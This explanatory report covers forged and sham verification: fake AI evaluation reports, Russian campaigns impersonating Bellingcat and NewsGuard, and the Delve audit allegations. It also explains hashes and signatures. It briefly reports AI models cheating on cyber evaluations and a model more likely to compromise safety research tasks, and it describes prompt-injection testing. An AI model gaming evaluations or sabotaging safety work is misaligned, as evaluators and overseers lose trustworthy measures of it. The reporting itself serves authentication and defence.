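# Impersonation of fact-checkers, auditors and AI safety evaluators, and how to authenticate their findings

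## What verifiers do and how they can be impersonated

A verifier is a body that checks other people's claims and publishes what it finds. Fact-checkers check public statements, auditors check a company's accounts or security practices, and AI evaluators check what an AI model can do and how safely it behaves. A relying party is anyone who acts on a verifier's finding without repeating the check. Nearly everyone who reads a finding is a relying party, because repeating the check is usually slow, expensive or impossible. Attackers can exploit this reliance, because relying parties will trust a fake document if they believe it came from a verifier they trust.

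Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to handle its email and calendars, but the hospital's buyer worries that a stranger could hijack the model by hiding instructions in a message. The buyer has no way to test for this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government evaluator, tested for it in GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the model, ran it on cloud servers with high-end AI chips, and planted attacks in simulated emails, calendar events and documents. No publicly known attack succeeded. When an automated system tailored attacks to the model, it appeared to resist them longer than other downloadable models did. CAISI keeps this test private, so even a buyer with enough money and engineers could not rerun it and would have to rely on the report.

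Officials also rely on verifiers' findings. The UK government says it will use findings from its AI institute to inform policy. When CAISI found in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", in a statement that CAISI's parent agency, NIST, published with the results. Sometimes a finding takes effect without any further human decision. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* explains that under Meta's fact-checking programme, a fact-checker's label on a post reduced the number of people who saw it.

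### Who publishes findings about AI models, and in what form

Much of what outsiders know about a model comes from its developer. A model card is a short document published with an AI model that states its maker, uses, limits and test results. A system card is a developer's longer report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards at release. An evaluation report describes tests run on a model by its developer or an outside evaluator. Readers rely on a developer's documents as they do on a verifier's, although a developer writing about its own product is not a verifier, and a forger can copy them just as easily. Verifiers also rely on these documents. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, citing the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

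Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a 319-page PDF (Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Somebody has also turned it into an unofficial web page on a personal site, apparently for convenience. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra as a web page on a separate site for safety documents, and OpenAI's main site carries a shorter overview that repeats some of the text. So a reader can find good-faith versions of one document at several addresses, some of which the developer does not control.

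Among outside evaluators, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has one of the longer public records. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR marks twelve as partnerships with the developer and three, all on Chinese models, as having no company involvement. If a report looks suspicious, the developer can confirm that a partnership evaluation happened, but only METR can confirm an evaluation done without the company. METR takes no payment for the work, though companies give it access to models. It publishes mainly on its own site. It also posts the executive summaries of longer pieces, such as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the newsletter service Substack and directs readers to the full text.

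The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began testing models in November 2023. For two years it shared results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes steadily, mostly as blog posts on its site. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is available as a web page and a PDF. AISI hosts the PDF at an Amazon storage address instead of on its own domain, so a careful reader who distrusts unfamiliar addresses could mistake the genuine report for a fake.

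The American body's name causes a different difficulty. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government has since adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the body's home page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The research institute Simula also runs a similarly named Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), which reviews system cards. A reader could easily mistake a genuine letter headed "CAISSI" for a clumsy fake.

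CAISI publishes its reports either as PDFs with a web summary or only as web pages. The GLM-5.2 assessment is a 21-page PDF with July 8, 2026 on its cover, but it gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", the day NIST (2026) released the web summary. Probably nobody updated the cover, but the same mismatch in a document of unknown origin would look like evidence of forgery.

Other organizations publish findings too. The security company Irregular published its results on GPT-6 Astra on its website, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes an international network on AI measurement whose members include government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The more such organizations there are, the less likely a hospital buyer is to know what a genuine report from any one of them looks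 like.

### Impersonation, compromise and sham verifiers

Impersonation means falsely claiming to represent a verifier, or presenting a document as the work of a verifier that did not produce it. For example, a fraudster emails a hospital a PDF that carries an evaluator's logo and praises a model the evaluator has never tested. Before buying the model, the hospital needs to check the PDF's origin by finding the same report on the evaluator's own site, asking the evaluator, or checking a digital signature.

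Compromise means taking control of a verifier's real accounts, keys or systems. For example, a thief could use a web editor's stolen password to post a false safety warning on an evaluator's real site. If the buyer then checks the site, they will find the warning there and have reason to believe it. Only the verifier can prevent this, by making its logins hard to steal, limiting who can publish, and watching for posts its staff didn't write. In August 2026, the AI evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its servers, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

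A sham verifier issues findings in its own name without doing the checks it reports. For example, a company might sell "tested safe" certificates for models that its staff have never run. Checking where the certificates came from doesn't help, because the company did issue them. The defence is evidence of the work itself, such as test records, an accreditor who inspects the company, or a second evaluator who gets the same result. Critics have accused the compliance start-up Delve of this kind of sham verification.

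A defense against one of these can easily be mistaken for a defense against all of them. A signature scheme would expose the fraudster's PDF, but it would not stop the company selling certificates, which could sign every one. If the stolen access included the signing key, the scheme would help the thief.

### A genuine report can still be wrong

A document is authentic if it comes from the body it names, has integrity if nobody has changed it since that body issued it, and is valid if what it says is correct. A document can have some of these properties without the others. A forged report may happen to give a true score, and a real report loses its integrity if someone changes a single digit. For example, CAISI gave GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, and gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2. Changing 21.4 to 61.4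 would put GLM-5.2 ahead.

An authentic, unaltered document can still contain errors. Anthropic issued its system card on June 9, 2026, and published a corrected version two days later. According to the changelog, figures in three sections had been labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and the text had given the wrong setting for Fable's best result on one test. Anyone who saved the first version has a genuine PDF that contains these errors.

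Those were slips that Anthropic caught quickly, but other errors have deeper causes. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a shortcut to the answer and nobody notices, the evaluator will honestly report a score that overstates the model's skill. Findings also go out of date. AISI's December trends report gave roughly eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. By February 2026 the institute's estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then exceeded that pace too. The eight-month figure was defensible as a bound, but anyone who planned around it would have expected much slower progress than occurred.

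Verifiers can also examine what a report emphasizes. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points to an AISI result in Anthropic's card that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula objects that the card gives this result little prominence beneath a reassuring headline, and it found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation. It also found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card, so readers can confirm little about those results beyond who published them.

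Genuine reports can disagree. In July 2026, CAISI put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month and updated on August 12, puts the same model at 24% on the same test. Small differences in set-up could account for the gap, and CAISI warns that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's online service might give different results from testing a downloaded copy. A discrepancy between two documents is therefore a reason to ask the issuer, but only weak evidence of tampering.

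### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing 21.4 to 61.4 in a report would flip about half of those bits. Anyone can compute a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one; blind guessing would take on the order of 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. If an evaluator posts a report's hash on its site, the hospital's buyer can compute the hash of the emailed copy and compare it with the posted one. A match means that the copy is identical to the file the evaluator hashed. The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the posted hash, because a forger can hash a forged report and send both. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean fraud. Anthropic's June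 revision also standardised the card's spelling to American English, which alone would have changed the hash.

A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In RSA, an older method, the public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. The private key is a third number, *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *d* and then to the power *e*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, gives back the original number. To sign a report with hash *h*, the evaluator computes *s* = *h*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n* and publishes *s*. (Real systems pad the hash first to block some known attacks.) The buyer computes *s*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n* and compares the result with the hash of their copy. If the two match, someone who holds *d* signed exactly this file. Nobody knows a practical way to forge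 such a signature without factoring *n*, which is infeasible with today's methods if *n* is large enough. The buyer still has to get the right public key, and the evaluator has to keep *d* secret. The signature remains valid even if the report later turns out to be mistaken.

### What an attacker may want

The obvious aim of impersonating a verifier is to deceive the public. Cardiff University describes Russian state-backed outlets that copy the language and format of fact-checking to make false stories seem credible. A developer with a weak product, or one of its resellers, could similarly use a fake evaluation report to make the product look good.

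An attacker may instead want to discredit the verifier, and a fake can do that even if people eventually spot it. An absurd or partisan finding under an evaluator's name damages the evaluator while it circulates, and afterwards leaves people less sure of the real findings. Attackers can also target individual staff. Russia's security service, the FSB, used an AI-generated video to accuse a journalist at the investigative group Bellingcat of helping to plot the hijacking of a Russian jet. Wasting a verifier's time takes even less skill, and it works even if nobody outside the target believes the material. Cardiff University calls this flooding and gives the example of Operation Overload, a Russian campaign that sends mass emails and fake videos to newsrooms and fact-checkers to take up their time.

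Other attackers impersonate evaluators to gain access to computers or models, and care little about what the report says. People at AI companies expect long PDFs and links from evaluators, so "draft findings attached" is a good pretext for getting them to install malware. Attackers could also pose as testers to reach a restricted model. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, which criminals would want and the public cannot get.

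Finally, a forged finding could move a share price. According to CAISI, Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was valued at $65 billion by July 17. That is about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million, so the price depends heavily on what investors expect of the company's models. A fake government assessment would need to go undetected only long enough for the forger to trade on it.

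## How fact-checkers and investigators have been impersonated

Attackers have targeted fact-checkers and investigative journalists for years, so the public record of these attacks is unusually detailed. Most of the known culprits are Russian. They publish invented findings under a real organization's name, set up their own fact-checking organizations, and send fabricated material to real fact-checkers in the hope that someone will write about it.

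### A fake Bellingcat report

In early October 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, announced €1 billion in new aid for Ukraine. On October 7 the X account @GuhanKarnan posted a video with the logo of Bellingcat, an investigative group. According to the post, Merz "personally receives at least 25 percent" of every tranche of aid.

The post tagged Bellingcat, Merz and 14 news organizations, including a Munich newspaper, several Ukrainian outlets, Reuters, the BBC and CNN. The tags make more sense if the poster wanted journalists to notice the video, because someone who only wanted to persuade German voters would have little reason to tag CNN.

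The video also displayed an invented quotation from Higgins saying that Merz would make at least €250 million from the next military aid package. That is 25% of the €1 billion Merz had just announced, so a viewer who looked up the news would find a real package of the right size. According to The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Matryoshka bots accuse France's Macron of militarism* (2026), the fake video also claimed that Ukrainian officials would share most of the remaining money and that a similar scheme had tripled the income of the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

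The American fact-checking site Lead Stories debunked the video within a day. According to its article *Bellingcat Did NOT Publish Report* (2026), staff emailed Bellingcat, which denied making the video and called it "part of a long running Russian disinformation operation". They searched Bellingcat's website for Merz's name and got no results. A Google search for the exact words of the Higgins quotation led them to The Insider's article about the fake. They also looked for reports of such a scheme from established news organizations and found none.

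Bellingcat's denial is the strongest evidence here. Finding nothing on its website would prove less on its own, because an organization can post a video on social media without putting it on its site. Lead Stories didn't have to investigate Merz's finances, because the claim's only support was its attribution to Bellingcat, which Lead Stories had shown to be false.

### Operation Overload

The Insider attributes the video to a Russian operation known by three names. According to Recorded Future (2024), the news agency AFP and Antibot4Navalny, a volunteer group that tracks Russian bots, published findings on it in January 2024 under the name Matryoshka. The Finnish software company CheckFirst called it Operation Overload in June 2024, and Microsoft calls it Storm-1679. CheckFirst at first treated Matryoshka as one visible part of a larger campaign, but researchers now mostly use the names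 interchangeably.

The Merz video was one of a batch. Another falsely showed Kimberly Kagan accusing Macron of "toxic masculinity" for watching a missile test. Kagan is president of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank whose name the operation often uses. A third video used the branding of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and tracks false claims, to claim that AI had generated the footage of the test. France had in fact launched the missile, from a submarine on October 6. The NewsGuard fake is the closest of these to a forged fact-check because it used a verifier's name to try to persuade people that a real event was fake.

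CheckFirst and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online manipulation, have published most of the figures on the operation's size. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* drew on material that more than 20 fact-checking organizations had received and shared. CheckFirst updated the figures in its third *Operation Overload* report in 2025. ISD has sampled the operation's posts on social media and published its latest figures in *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026).

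| Period | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to mid-2024 | CheckFirst | More than 800 organizations targeted, with nearly 2,400 tweets and over 200 emails |
| September 2024 to mid-2025 | CheckFirst | Over 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes, using the identities of more than 180 people and institutions |
| January to March 2025 | ISD | 135 fakes, impersonating more than 80 organizations |
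| 21 days before Germany's September 2026 elections | ISD | 269 posts about state and local elections |

These figures come from different samples and overlap in time, so they can't be added together. Emails could have risen from 200 to 700 partly because more recipients passed their mail to CheckFirst. Even so, the operation borrowed 180 identities in less than a year, which shows it can readily find names to use.

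Operation Overload has changed whom it impersonates. In early 2025 it often impersonated academics. Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts*, a summary of ISD's research, says this was probably because academics have authority but few members of the public know them. AI evaluators fit that description too. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) found that by the second quarter, posts impersonating individuals had fallen by 30 percentage points to 7% of the total, while posts impersonating media organizations had risen from 50% to 70%. ISD thinks the operators wanted to produce material faster and more simply. They still impersonated investigators, though. In posts about Moldova, which was about to hold an election, they impersonated Bellingcat more often than anyone except Euronews.

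### NewsGuard's count, and the fakes of NewsGuard

In September 2026, NewsGuard published the largest count of forged reports, finding at least 906 fakes under the names of 163 news outlets in 21 countries since March 2023 (Novaknown, *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands*, 2026). Forgers used Euronews's name most often, 82 times. NewsGuard attributes the fakes to Matryoshka and two other Russian campaigns, Storm-1516 and Doppelganger. Storm-1516 makes fewer and more elaborate fakes. Doppelganger, which cloned whole news sites, has slowed sharply since 2024.

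NewsGuard's count covers fake news reports, so it is weak evidence of how often forgers impersonate fact-checkers or investigators. It includes 25 fakes of NewsGuard's own reports, about 3% of the total. Those fakes exploit NewsGuard's reputation for judging which reports are true, whereas a fake Euronews bulletin exploits a broadcaster's reputation for reporting events.

The trend is also uncertain. NewsGuard found 44 fakes from January to June 2025 and 421 in the same months of 2026, and at first announced a rise of 850%. It later added an editor's note that its 2025 searches had been less rigorous, so part of the increase comes from more thorough searching. Wannenmacher (2026) points out in *Russische Medienfälschungen* that the count covers only the fakes somebody detected. NewsGuard estimates that Matryoshka alone posts around a dozen fake videos a day, which would be about 2,200 in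 six months, or five times the number NewsGuard counted from all three campaigns.

NewsGuard first reported being a target itself in August 2025, two weeks after it published a report on Matryoshka's false claims about Moldova. After the Moldova report came out, videos in NewsGuard's style began to appear, as Maitland and Sadeghi describe in *Russia's Latest Target*. Some used the company's authority to make claims about Moldova, such as that NewsGuard had recorded more than 129 cases of election manipulation there. Others alleged that its editors had taken $150,000 to publish the Moldova report.

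Those two messages undermine each other, because a viewer who believes that NewsGuard takes bribes has no reason to believe its figure of 129 cases. The operators may not have cared, since different viewers would see different videos and either message could do some damage. Maitland and Sadeghi, who work for NewsGuard, interpreted the whole batch as retaliation.

NewsGuard and Antibot4Navalny found the videos in 41 posts on X and 10 on Bluesky. NewsGuard reported them to both platforms on August 1. By August 5, neither platform had told NewsGuard its decision. Bluesky had removed seven of the ten posts by the time NewsGuard wrote about them, and X had removed none.

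### Invented fact-checkers

Propagandists can invent a fact-checker instead of impersonating a real one, such as Bellingcat, that could deny the forgery. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a site called War on Fakes appeared and presented itself as a fact-checking service. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How a Purported Fact-Checking Site Spreads Russian Propaganda* describes a War on Fakes article that, under the guise of debunking a myth, claimed Ukrainians were using professional actors and editing software to stage images of dead Russian soldiers and ruined cities. The article also claimed that Hollywood producers were gathering in Poland and would soon cross the border to make more.

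The prediction gave readers a reason to dismiss future photographs, which a false story about one battle can't do. The fact-check format suits this purpose well because people expect a fact-checker to tell them that a convincing picture is fake.

War on Fakes is a sham fact-checker. A reader unsure whether such a site does any checking might look for a respected body that vouches for it, but Russia has since imitated that kind of body too. The Global Fact-Checking Network, whose founders include the Russian state news agency TASS, has a name easily confused with that of the International Fact-Checking Network, an established body that assesses fact-checkers against a code of principles. A reader who knows only that good fact-checkers belong to an international network could take membership of either as a mark of quality.

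In November 2019, during a televised election debate between Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn, the British Conservative Party's press office renamed its Twitter account "factcheckUK" and posted attacks on Labour styled as fact-checks. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, called the move inappropriate and misleading. The party replied that the account's handle, @CCHQPress, had stayed the same, so anyone could see who ran it.

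That defense was literally true, but many viewers would not have known that CCHQ stands for Conservative Campaign Headquarters. The account also kept its blue tick, which at the time meant that Twitter had confirmed who owned the account. Twitter had correctly confirmed that the Conservatives owned it, but to someone scrolling past during the debate, the tick would have looked like confirmation that "factcheckUK" was a real fact-checker.

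### Flooding real fact-checkers

Operation Overload is named for its habit of sending fakes directly to the people whose job is to expose them. The operators make a fake, such as a photograph of anti-Ukrainian graffiti or a video with a broadcaster's logo, and post it on Telegram, X and websites they control. Then they email the links to newsrooms and fact-checkers and ask them to check whether the material is real.

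One operation puts the same picture in several places, so a fact-checker who follows the links may conclude that it is spreading and worth debunking. Publishing a debunk then brings the claim to readers who would never have seen it on an obscure Telegram channel.

These emails take up time even if nobody publishes anything. In *Operation “Overload”*, Debunk.org, a fact-checking organization that was one of the targets, cites an analysis of 120 such emails it received. At an hour each, they would take one person three full working weeks.

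CheckFirst found more than 250 fact-checks and debunks that mentioned the operation's fakes by mid-2024, and concluded that the operation had achieved its goals in its first months. The number is good evidence that the operation got fact-checkers to cover its fakes, but weaker evidence that it persuaded anyone, because those articles told readers the material was fake.

Reporting from Germany supports the idea that the operators want press coverage. In *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen*, an investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, Bernhard (2026) examined fakes about the September 2026 state elections. Germany's domestic intelligence agency had warned in August that the campaign was targeting state and local politicians for the first time. Many of the fakes claimed to come from German media but were in English, and some of the accompanying posts were in Spanish or in Japanese, which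 few voters in a German state election would read. CORRECTIV had received emails asking it to check the operation's fakes, and Germany's interior ministry also thinks the campaign wants journalists and politicians to mention them. This makes it hard for newsrooms to decide whether to answer a fake publicly, because doing so may give the operators the coverage they want.

Flooding fact-checkers with emails seems to work less well once they recognize the tactic. According to SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, the operation was still running after at least a year and a half, but its effect on fact-checkers, particularly in Southeast Europe, had shrunk considerably. SEE Check credits greater awareness and better digital security. Editors who have seen many of these emails can probably recognize new ones without starting a new investigation.

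### How many people see the fakes, and who believes them

CheckFirst's 2025 report describes an "alarming surge" in the volume and complexity of the fakes. ISD looked at the same operation a few weeks later and called its influence underwhelming. The conclusions differ partly because CheckFirst mainly counted what the operators produced and whom they contacted, while ISD looked for signs that real people were responding.

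ISD examined about 300 accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok from the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73% of the posts in the sample, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and the other two platforms had removed more than 90%. ISD found no substantial engagement from genuine users on the remaining posts. Some posts on X had received all their reposts within one minute, which suggests bots, and some TikTok accounts had more likes than views. Posts on Bluesky, where ISD detected no bots, averaged less than one like.

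The removal figures may overstate how well X removes such posts. All 41 posts that NewsGuard found in August 2025 were still online when NewsGuard wrote about them, although that was a small batch and only a few days had passed.

Later evidence from Germany is consistent with ISD's. Bernhard found that the 2026 election fakes reached hardly anyone, although X's view counts suggested audiences in the tens of thousands. In its 2026 investigation, ISD also found signs of artificial engagement, recycled stories and basic production errors. ISD judged that the posts had little direct reach unless the media or other people amplified them.

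A few fakes have drawn millions of views. In February 2025 a video in the style of the entertainment channel E! News falsely claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid for Hollywood celebrities to visit Kyiv. According to Maitland and Sadeghi, it reached 31 million views after Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. shared it. Cybersecurity Help reports an ISD count of 4.2 million views for what appears to be the same video; ISD may have counted fewer posts or counted earlier. Novaknown reports that a fake edition of a Euronews program drew millions of views in July 2026. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation attributed that fake to Matryoshka.

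Averages can therefore mislead. Suppose an operation makes 600 fakes, and 599 of them get 1,000 genuine views each while the last gets 31 million. The 599 failures account for only about 2% of the total views. A researcher who sampled 50 of the fakes would probably miss the hit and conclude that the operation had almost no audience. Maitland and Sadeghi similarly argue that one hit can justify 99 failures to whoever is paying.

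Fakes of verifiers, however, have drawn much less attention than the widely seen ones that impersonated an entertainment channel and a broadcaster. NewsGuard saw no sign that the August 2025 videos in its name had spread widely, and ISD found little genuine engagement with the posts about Moldova, which often impersonated Bellingcat. This may be because fewer people recognize a verifier's logo. Those who do include journalists and officials, so a small audience could still matter. AI systems can also pick up a fake that few people have seen. According to Wannenmacher, NewsGuard found Google's AI search summaries repeating a forged magazine story as fact three days after the story appeared, though Google said it could not reproduce the result.

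View counts don't measure whether people believed what they saw, but an experiment on AI fact-checking offers some indirect evidence. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to judge political headlines with or without a chatbot's verdict on each. The chatbot correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less.

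So a mistaken verdict can lead people to doubt a true story, which is what the fake NewsGuard video about the French missile test was meant to do. But the chatbot's mistakes were unintentional, and participants saw its verdicts in a survey rather than among other posts in a feed. A forged verdict from a fact-checker people already trust might persuade more of them, or they might scroll past it.

The effect on trust is even harder to judge. Novaknown argues that the forgers gain even when they are caught, because viewers learn from each exposed fake that a familiar logo proves nothing. That is plausible, and the lesson is healthy up to a point, but it does harm if people also stop believing the real Bellingcat. Researchers could test this by showing some people an exposed fake, then comparing their trust in Bellingcat's genuine reports with that of a control group.

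## Audit reports issued without a real audit

War on Fakes looked like a fact-checker but did no honest checking. Auditors can similarly sign reports about security tests they never ran. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of arranging such reports for hundreds of companies, including several well-known AI start-ups. Delve denies this, and no court or professional body appears to have decided who is right.

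### What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates are

Cloud hosts, payroll processors and other companies that hold customers' data have to persuade those customers that the data is safe. It is cheaper for one auditor to examine a company's controls and write a report for all its customers than for each customer to send its own inspectors. Controls are safeguards such as backups, access rules and staff training. In the United States the report is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months for Delve's clients.

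Only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) may issue a SOC 2 report, and the firm must follow the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The client describes its systems and lists its controls. The auditor then designs and runs tests, and writes up the results and an overall opinion.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Companies called certification bodies audit clients and then issue the certificates; ISO, which publishes the standard, does not. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, assess the certification bodies, but an unaccredited one can sell certificates too. A buyer therefore needs to know who issued a certificate and whether the issuer is accredited.

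Dozens of software vendors help companies prepare for SOC 2 audits. Most are not CPA firms, so they refer clients to firms that can sign the reports. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published a month before the Delve allegations, warned that these vendors were pressing auditors to work too fast. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that you could "compare any five of their reports" and find that only the client's logo differed. Schellman competes for this work, but anyone with five reports can make the same comparison.

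The auditor must be independent of the client, so it can't run the controls it judges. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains that the AICPA's ethics code also requires the auditor to set its own fee and decide what to examine and how long to take. A vendor that bundles an audit with its software and sets the audit's price may impair the auditor's independence. The code can also bar advertisements that promise a clean result.

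### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023 by two former MIT students, sells software that it says gets companies ready for an audit in days. In late December 2025, several hundred of its clients received an anonymous email saying that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports. People at some of those clients compared what they knew, and one of them published the results. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) counted 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II, and 81 ISO 27001 forms among the 575 leaked files.

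DeepDelver then searched the reports for particular sentences:

| Shared text | Who should have written it | Reports containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Security software scans devices automatically | Client | 493 of 494 |
| An ungrammatical sentence about security policies | Client | 492 of 494 |
| No customers left, so the auditor could not test data deletion | Auditor | 259 of 259 Type II |
| No significant staff changes, so the auditor could not test how the company announced them | Auditor | 259 of 259 Type II |
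| No security incidents, so the auditor could not test the response to them | Auditor | 259 of 259 Type II |

Shared wording in the clients' descriptions is fairly weak evidence of fraud, since a vendor can reasonably give its clients a template. Identical findings by the auditor are harder to explain. If each of the 259 companies independently had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all of them did so would be 0.9<sup>259</sup>, or about one in 700 billion. It is more plausible that none of them had a security incident, since a 99% chance of avoiding one at each company would give about a 7% chance that all 259 did. But the same word is missing from that finding in all 259 reports, in the phrase "because there no security incidents".

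DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and overall opinion, although the clients had not yet supplied a signature, a company description or a network diagram. This doesn't prove that those clients had supplied no evidence, because they could have uploaded it elsewhere on Delve's platform. But some rows of the spreadsheet had random letters such as "sdf" in place of a company name, and those rows had also produced draft reports, at least one of which included an auditor's report. There was no company to audit, so that text must have come from a template.

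A template would do little harm if an auditor later tested everything and rewrote whatever was wrong. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports for a company called Ziina and found that the only difference was the digital signature of the audit firm, Accorp, on the final version. DeepDelver says the same is true of every other company in the spreadsheet, though the post gives only a couple of examples. Another client, Duos Edge, had replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own, but its report still had the same tests and conclusions as the rest, as one would expect if nobody had adapted the audit to the company.

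According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's clients in the preceding six months had used Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient Certification for ISO 27001. DeepDelver calls both firms Indian "certification mills" with little real presence in the United States. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate. The post accuses two more firms, Accorian and Glocert, on thinner evidence. The case against Accorian rests largely on a draft that had Accorian's cover but Accorp's licence number, which could be Delve's mistake. For Glocert, DeepDelver mostly cites company records showing that its British arm was dormant. DeepDelver thinks Delve probably misled a fifth firm, Prescient Assurance, which had written tests and conclusions specific to its client.

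### Delve's answer, and what has happened since

Delve says in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue reports. According to the company, its software collects evidence and provides a draft, then licensed auditors, whom clients can choose themselves, test the controls independently and write the final version. Delve says the reports resemble each other because many companies adopt the same standard controls and because it uses templates that auditors provide.

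That would explain why hundreds of reports list the same controls, and perhaps why they describe the same tests, but not how auditors found that none of the 259 companies had lost a customer.

In April Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, conceded more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said it was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free re-audits, and halting any automation that interacted with audit work. He also accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretenses, copying its internal data and using it in a smear campaign. In December, according to an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik had told clients that human error had made the spreadsheet public. In both accounts he treated the spreadsheet as Delve's own, so its authenticity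 isn't really in dispute. If the leaker was malicious, the quotations may be selective, but that doesn't make the documents false.

The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve, a move that Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc. named three clients that were moving to rival platforms, including the AI coding company Lovable. These decisions show that some of Delve's partners and customers had lost confidence in it, but they are not findings of fraud.

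The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. It can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that license accountants. It has not announced a conclusion.

Delve is also a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a widely used AI software tool (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The suit also names LiteLLM's maker, BerriAI, whose compliance Delve had certified, according to what appears to be a Business Insider article reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. To win against Delve, the plaintiff would presumably have to show that a proper audit would have made a difference, since even a company with a genuine SOC 2 report can be breached.

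### Why a signature would not have helped

If one of Delve's clients sent its SOC 2 report to a hospital, the hospital could confirm that the report was authentic by checking the signature and phoning Accorp, even if nobody had tested the controls, as DeepDelver alleges.

It isn't clear whether Accorp's mark on the reports was a cryptographic signature or just a stamp on the page, but the result would be the same. Delve says that it doesn't sign audit reports and that licensed firms issue them. DeepDelver also says that the audit firms signed. They disagree about what the firms did before signing. (Accorp's denial that it is affiliated with Delve is different from a denial that it signed.)

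A signature could still make it easier for a regulator or court to hold the firm responsible afterwards, because a firm that has signed 200 reports with its own key can't easily claim that somebody else wrote them.

A company with a sham report may still have good security. Scape, a client of Delve, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and work independently of Delve, and that the question is whether Delve properly verified them. Scape may well be right about its systems, but its customers wanted a SOC 2 report so that they wouldn't have to take Scape's word for it.

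### Would the same tests expose a sham AI evaluator?

DeepDelver's main test was to compare many reports from one source. That is normally hard with SOC 2 reports, because companies share them only with specified readers, and a customer who sees one report can't tell that 492 others contain the same sentence. DeepDelver needed a leak to compare the reports, but some of the evidence was public. Many of Delve's clients had "trust pages" listing their security measures, and DeepDelver found that 321 of 322 showed identical sets of SOC 2 controls, according to Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*.

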